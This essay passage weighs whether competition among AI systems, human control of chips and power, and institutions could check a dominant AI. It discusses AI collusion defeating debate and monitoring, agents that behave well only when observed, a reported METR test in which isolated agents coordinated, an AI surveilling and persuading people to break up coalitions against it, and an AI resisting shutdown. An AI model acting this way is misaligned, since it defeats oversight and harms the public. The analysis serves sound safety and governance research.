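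Open-weight models make it harder for one AI to outmatch all the others, because many people can run a fairly capable system of their own. But they also make enforcement harder, because nobody can shut down every copy of a dangerous model.

Companies whose models get similar test scores can still differ in strength. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies, which would make it a hundred times as strong under Lanchester's square law.

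### Whether AI research could open a gap

AI companies now use their own systems to build better ones, and a company that does this well could pull away from its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

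Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but informal polls of people judging their own work are weak evidence. METR's main estimate is stronger evidence, but it concerns "well specified tasks", as METR is quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and seizing power would involve many tasks that are not well specified.

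Faster research could widen the capability gap even if no rival fell further behind in time. If a rival stays four months behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, the gap is a little under 5 points. If the leader gains 28 points a year, the gap is more than 9. If the two started level and the leader sped up to 28 points a year while the rival stayed at 14, the leader would be 14 points ahead after a year.

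Outsiders might not notice that AI R&D is accelerating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI systems improving themselves) that the acceleration is much clearer once one counts models that Anthropic has not released. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

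Public scores also rose quickly late in the year. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, put the top score in November 2026 at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April, while the earlier trend implied a rise of about 8. Some of the difference may arise because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models. Globaia also asked whether any company could hold the lead for more than a few weeks.

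A company's lead may also depend on secrets that do not last. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had withheld details of its acceleration partly because they could show others how to go faster. If he is right, rivals could catch up by learning the same methods. The evidence from 2026 supports rough parity among the leading companies' public models, but it gives little reason to expect that parity would survive a year in which AI did most of the research.

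### Coalitions that leave people out

Even if several AI systems stayed close in strength, they might not protect people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of AI systems can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

Collusion would undermine attempts to use AI systems to check one another. In one proposal, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them. In another, a weaker, trusted system monitors a stronger, untrusted one. Neither works if the two systems cooperate against the human. Hammond and colleagues also warn that similar systems may fail in the same way at the same time, and that a group of systems may develop dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has. Developers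 still test most systems in isolation, which would not reveal these problems.

Making each AI faithful to its owner would not prevent conflict, because the owners' interests may clash. Two countries' military systems could obey orders perfectly and still fight a war that killed the people they were supposed to protect.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a coalition with more than half of the power can exclude everyone else and then split again in the same way. This helps show when AI systems would want people as allies. Suppose three AI systems have powers of 8, 9 and 10, and people together have 3. The two weaker AIs have 17 of the total 30, enough to exclude everyone else, but the one with 9 would then exclude the one with 8. If people join them, neither AI has more than half of the coalition's 20, so neither can exclude its partners on its own. The model predicts that this coalition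 will rule and exclude the strongest AI.

If people have a power of only 0.5, their coalition with the same two AIs has a total power of 17.5, and the AI with 9 has more than half of it. People can no longer protect one AI from the other, and the same is true if they join any other pair. The three AIs therefore rule together and exclude people.

In this example, people do not need to match the power of any AI. They only need more power than the difference between the two AIs they join. This condition is much easier to meet than parity, but it is also easy to lose. It fails if the AIs become far stronger and the differences between them grow while people's power stays the same. It also fails if two AIs can verify each other's promises, because then neither needs a third party for protection.

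Being useful to a coalition would protect only some people. AI systems might want the help of a few generals or engineers and have no use for the rest of humanity. The objection is therefore strong if we are relying only on competition between AI systems to protect us. It is weaker if some of those systems care about people, since they would have a reason to include us even when they could win without us.

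### Chips, electricity and people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety depends more on AI systems' power, meaning their ability to change their surroundings, than on their intelligence. People can limit what a system controls even though they cannot easily limit what it can work out.

At present, AI systems also depend on people to keep running. People make the chips, run the power stations and repair both. Even a system cleverer than every engineer alive would stop if the electricity failed. If it understood this, it would have a reason to keep those people alive and working, even if it could defeat any army. Hart makes the same point about domination, that even the strongest need co-operation from others.

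The main difficulty is that an AI might not need many people. If 100,000 workers, or one person in 80,000, could keep enough chips and power stations running, a worldwide refusal to help would fail unless almost everyone joined. The AI could pay the workers, threaten them, or hide from them who they were working for.

Switching the AI off also requires knowing where it is running. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined three ways to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. These were destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high above the ground, shutting down the internet, and using other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. The first two would do immense harm to people, and he did not find any of the three dependable. An AI confined to a few known data centres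 would be much easier to stop.

AI systems would stop depending physically on people once machines could mine the materials, build the chip factories, run the power stations and make more machines without human help. Nobody knows when that will happen. METR's findings concern software research, which can speed up without new chip factories, and those take years to build. AI systems may therefore surpass people at research several years before they can do without people. But they might also find faster ways to build, and existing chips would keep working for some years if people stopped making new ones.

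The check would probably weaken gradually. Each time machines took over a job such as repairing power lines, fewer people would be able to stop an AI by refusing to work. An AI that expected to become independent of human workers soon could wait until then.

### What institutions could enforce in 2026

A court or a regulator is in effect a coalition that exists before anyone breaks the rules. Its officials do not have to find out in secret who else will act, and because acting is their job, they have less reason to let others take the risk. In 2026, governments and companies tried several ways of monitoring or restraining AI development, and these attempts show how much such institutions could enforce.

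The least binding was a call on 12 September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Nobody could make a company comply, and each has a reason to wait for its rivals, since it falls behind if it slows down alone. A company that pauses its own training can also restart it without anyone's permission.

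METR found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled, but most of the data came from before September, so the finding does not show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's advice. The company did finish training another internal model in September or October.

Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let in outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to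 publish.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but argued that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

METR's study of Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of outside evaluation. McCandlish said the study was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. For the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement about much of what it had seen.

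METR could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Like the critical talk that Wiessner recorded among the Ju/'hoansi, public criticism can alert others to a problem, but it restrains nobody unless others act on it. METR cannot stop a training run, and the companies choose who evaluates them.

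The White House accord of 29 September added voluntary promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

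The accord became more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. A company that misses them risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure, but the accord sets no legal penalty.

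Laws can impose penalties. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year, but the governor vetoed it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) instead requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size matters little to companies spending billions on computing, though public attention and the threat of stricter laws may matter more.

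All these measures act on companies, which own the data centres and can turn off their AI systems. The measures may therefore help to prevent an AI from becoming too strong, and governments could go further by closing a data centre or arresting its managers. The measures offer less protection once an AI can act without its company's permission. Inspectors might also fail to act because a company has hidden how capable its AI has become.

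### Trade between unequal parties

In *AI rights for human safety*, Salib and Goldstein also look for a way to avoid the conflict their models predict between people and AIs. They attribute this conflict partly to the law, which treats an AI as its company's property. A company has a strong reason to switch off or reprogram a system that shares only 40% of its goals if it could have one that shares 80%. The AI would foresee this and have a reason to resist, which would make people more determined to shut it down.

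Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off would not help much either, because people could break the promise later, and a right not to be switched off benefits the AI only by making its owner worse off. The two sides also could not simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue.

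Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. People might promise an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, for example. Each side would give up something it values less than what it gets. Over time, many small bargains could be worth more to both sides than defeating the other, which would end the trade.

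People could have something to trade even if AI systems did everything better. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or make one repair. A repair takes the AI as long as writing 10 programs, but takes the person only as long as writing one. If the AI gives the person five programs for each repair, both are better off. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. It gives the AI a reason to trade as long as its time is scarce, but not necessarily a reason to keep people alive if a new machine could use their land and energy more productively.

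The trade does not need parity, but the legal rights need somebody strong enough to enforce them. If an AI refuses to pay for a repair, a court can order the seizure of its property, but the order works only if the people who carry it out can overcome any resistance. If an AI outmatched everyone, self-interest would give it a reason to pay only while trade was more useful to it than force.

Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not prevent every conflict, and regard the rights as a foundation for further legal duties on AI systems. The main objection is that trade could undermine people's power to enforce those duties. If people pay with computing power, every bargain lets AI systems run more copies of themselves. Both sides could gain from each exchange while people gradually lost the ability to punish an AI that broke its contracts.

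## Whether a coalition can form under the watch of the one it opposes

People who could together defeat a bully, a ruler or an AI system first have to agree to act without the target finding out. The conspirators Wrangham describes needed this secrecy to surprise their victim. A target who learns of a plot can attack the plotters one at a time, pay some of them to drop out, or gather allies.

Suppose again that a bully takes food worth 3 from each of ten neighbours, that any six of them could overpower him, and that the risk of injury is as bad for each attacker as losing food worth 1. Six plotters would each gain 2 by attacking. If the bully hears of the plot, he can promise to leave one plotter's food alone. That plotter now gains 3 at no risk, the other five are too few, and the bully still takes 27 of the 30. To break a plot of all ten, he would have to buy off five and would keep 15.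 Larger plots are therefore harder to break with bribes, but the bully is also more likely to hear of them.

### Knowing what the others know

People who all hate the same bully may still do nothing, because each is unsure whether the others would join in. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose two neighbours can overpower a bully only if both attack. Each gains 3 if they succeed and loses 12 if he attacks alone, so he should attack only if he thinks the other is more than 80% likely to join him. Both hate the bully, but neither has said so, and both stay at home. Then one sends the other a note proposing to attack at dawn. The second man now knows that the first is willing, but the first does not know whether the note arrived, so he may stay at home to be safe. The second man can work this out, and may stay at home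 too. If he replies, he has the same doubt, because he cannot tell whether his reply arrived. If they talk face to face, each can see that the other has heard.

A thousand people who each complain to a friend learn little about how many others agree with them, but at a public meeting they can see how many have turned up. A ruler may therefore have more to fear from one meeting than from a lot of private grumbling.

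### Why rulers fall by surprise

People who dislike a ruler often pretend otherwise. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this *preference falsification* and used it to explain why some revolutions surprised almost everyone. In his model, each person has a private opinion between 0 (wholly for the government) and 1 (wholly for the opposition), and publicly supports one side or the other. The rewards for supporting a side grow with its number of supporters, but hiding one's real opinion is unpleasant. Each person ignores his own effect on the outcome because one person makes almost no difference.

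If both considerations count equally and grow in proportion, a person with an opinion of 0.7 supports the opposition once he expects at least 30% of people to do so. Someone at 0.9 needs to expect only 10%, and someone at 1 will speak out alone.

Suppose ten people have opinions of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. The first speaks out, so 10% of the group openly opposes the government. That is enough for the second, whose support brings in the third, until all ten oppose the government, including those who privately preferred it. If the second person's opinion is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the first remains alone. So one group can have a revolution while another with almost the same opinions appears content.

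In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him, predicted his fall in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Weeks before the tsar fell in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see the revolution. Rulers were no better informed. Louis XVI thought the middle class, which would form the backbone of the French Revolution, was his strongest support.

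These cases fit Kuran's model, but he chose them because they were surprising, and nobody can measure hidden opinions beforehand. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern tried to reconstruct them afterwards with a survey of 1,300 residents of Leipzig, where East Germans had demonstrated in 1989. According to a review by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, they concluded that people protested partly because they overestimated their chances. Lohmann thought the survey data were inadequate. The survey took place in 1990, when everyone knew the protests had succeeded, so people may have remembered being more confident than they were.

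The theory is also hard to use for prediction. *China at the Tipping Point?* (2013) drew on theories from the East German case to argue that China's regime was nearing the limits of its resilience. The regime is still in power, though the article noted that China's police were more skilled at repression than East Germany's.

### Secret police and informers

Secret police try to stop opponents from finding one another. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl 2024) covers 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010. It counts an agency as secret police if it answered directly to the ruler, hid its members and operations, specialised in spying on political opponents, and used methods such as torture and arbitrary arrest. Using a measure of protest built from eight datasets, it compares protest in the same country with and without secret police, allowing for worldwide changes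 from year to year. Countries had less protest when they had secret police, and the difference was larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994.

Governments do not create secret police at random, so other changes at the same time may explain part of this difference. The estimate was also less certain when limited to changes within a single regime.

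Choulis and colleagues suggest that secret police prevent protest in two ways. Informers identify organisers, whom the police can then arrest, and fear of informers keeps other people from trying. Romania's secret police had 450,000 informers by 1989, or about one for every 50 people. Krakowski (2022) describes how Eugeniusz Gatnar, a dissident in communist Poland who knew the secret police were following him, became almost obsessively careful to obey the law.

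Informers also make people distrust everyone else, since anyone might be one. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. They compared regions with different numbers of spies, including places on either side of administrative borders, to separate the effect of spying from other local differences. Where there had been more spies, people still trusted one another and public institutions less after German reunification. Such distrust makes it dangerous to be the first to say what one thinks.

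Surveillance may also anger people enough to make them protest. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, corrected their earlier evidence for this from Poland. They had used the number of Catholic priests corrupted by the secret police to estimate the effect of officers in each community. The correction cut the estimated increase in protest per additional officer from about 0.15 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much communities typically differ, to about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few communities. Their finding that surveillance reduced sabotage still held. They point out that they had other evidence for the effect on protest, but the case for it is now weaker.

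Romania's regime fell in December 1989 despite its informers. This can happen in Kuran's model because fear hides people's opinions without changing them. Once enough people see that others have stopped being afraid, there is too much dissent for informers to track.

### Software that watches

Informers are expensive, and they can lie or change sides. Cameras and software can do part of their work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition AI, and found that police bought more of it in the three months after unrest.

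Police bought more facial recognition where they expected trouble, so the team could not just compare unrest in places with more and less of it. Instead, they predicted unrest from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. They then tested whether conditions that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases cut the effect by a quarter. The same increase in facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. Purchases by other government departments made no detectable difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run places buying more technology.

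The police still chose where to buy, and censorship may affect the records of unrest. The purchases also predate today's language models, so they are evidence about recognising faces, not about reading messages. Police who bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. If this trend continued, a ruler would have fewer officers who might refuse to act against a crowd.

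In Kuran's examples, hidden opinions misled rulers as well as their opponents. But an AI that could read most people's messages would know who disliked it, while those people still would not know about one another. It might also predict who was likely to speak first, and delay that person's messages or settle their complaint before they discussed it with anyone, neither of which would look much like repression.

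An AI watching for plots against it would not need very accurate predictions. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are plotting, and the AI flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. With enough computing power, it might be able to follow them all closely, which a police force would struggle to do.

### Talking people out of it one by one

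Persuading someone to leave a coalition may be easier than arresting them, and it attracts less attention. The best current evidence on how well AI persuades is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

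AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

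Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to one indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

A temporary effect could still be enough to break up a coalition. In the example of ten people, moving the second person's opinion from 0.9 to 0.8, or 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, prevented the revolution. That shift is smaller than the average immediate effect of AI in the first three experiments. An AI that knew everyone's opinions would know whom to talk to, and could talk to that person again when the effect faded. However, nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

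The experiments do not show that AI could do this. Participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and opinions about someone who mistreats you are probably harder to change. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas someone considering joining a coalition may hear from relatives and friends. The Ju/'hoansi, for example, organised against offenders mainly by talking to people they already knew.

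People could use persuasive AI to build coalitions too, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could help small campaigns compete with richer ones. But the companies that control the models can decide which positions the models argue for. Private conversations also do not create common knowledge. If an AI separately convinced a thousand people that they should resist, each would still have to find out about the others.

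### When AI agents coordinate in private

AI agents could also form a coalition that people fail to notice. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together during a test in July.

Copies of the same model may find it easier to agree than people do. If two copies have the same information and reason in the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so they may need few messages or none. But copies with different instructions or experiences may decide differently, and a copy that reported the plan could do as much damage as a human informer.

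For now, people do most of the monitoring. Developers can record what agents write to one another and test how they behave. But agents may write far more than anyone can read, and any AI systems that developers use to check the messages may collude with the agents. Agents could also learn to behave well whenever they might be observed. Developers could then see only good behaviour and, like the Shah with his subjects, know little about what their agents would do unobserved.

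### What people would need to keep

People coordinating against an AI that watched them would need to communicate in a way it could not monitor. Encryption would not help if the AI had access to the phone that displayed the message. Meeting in person would work only away from cameras and microphones, and only if the AI could not infer from people's movements that they had met.

People would also have to know that the channel was safe, and know that the others knew it. Anyone who suspected that the AI was listening, or that the others thought it was, might stay silent even if it wasn't. They would also need to be sure that the other members were real people. Romania's secret police had to recruit informers, but an AI that could imitate people convincingly might invent most of a resistance movement's members.

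Secrecy would matter much less if people made their agreement openly while they were still stronger than the AI. A law could require officials to shut down a system under stated conditions, and everyone would know in advance who was supposed to act. The AI would also know the conditions, so it could hide that it had met them, or persuade voters and legislators to change them. Officials would therefore need evidence about its behaviour that it could not alter, and the public would need some way to discuss the law that did not pass through the AI.
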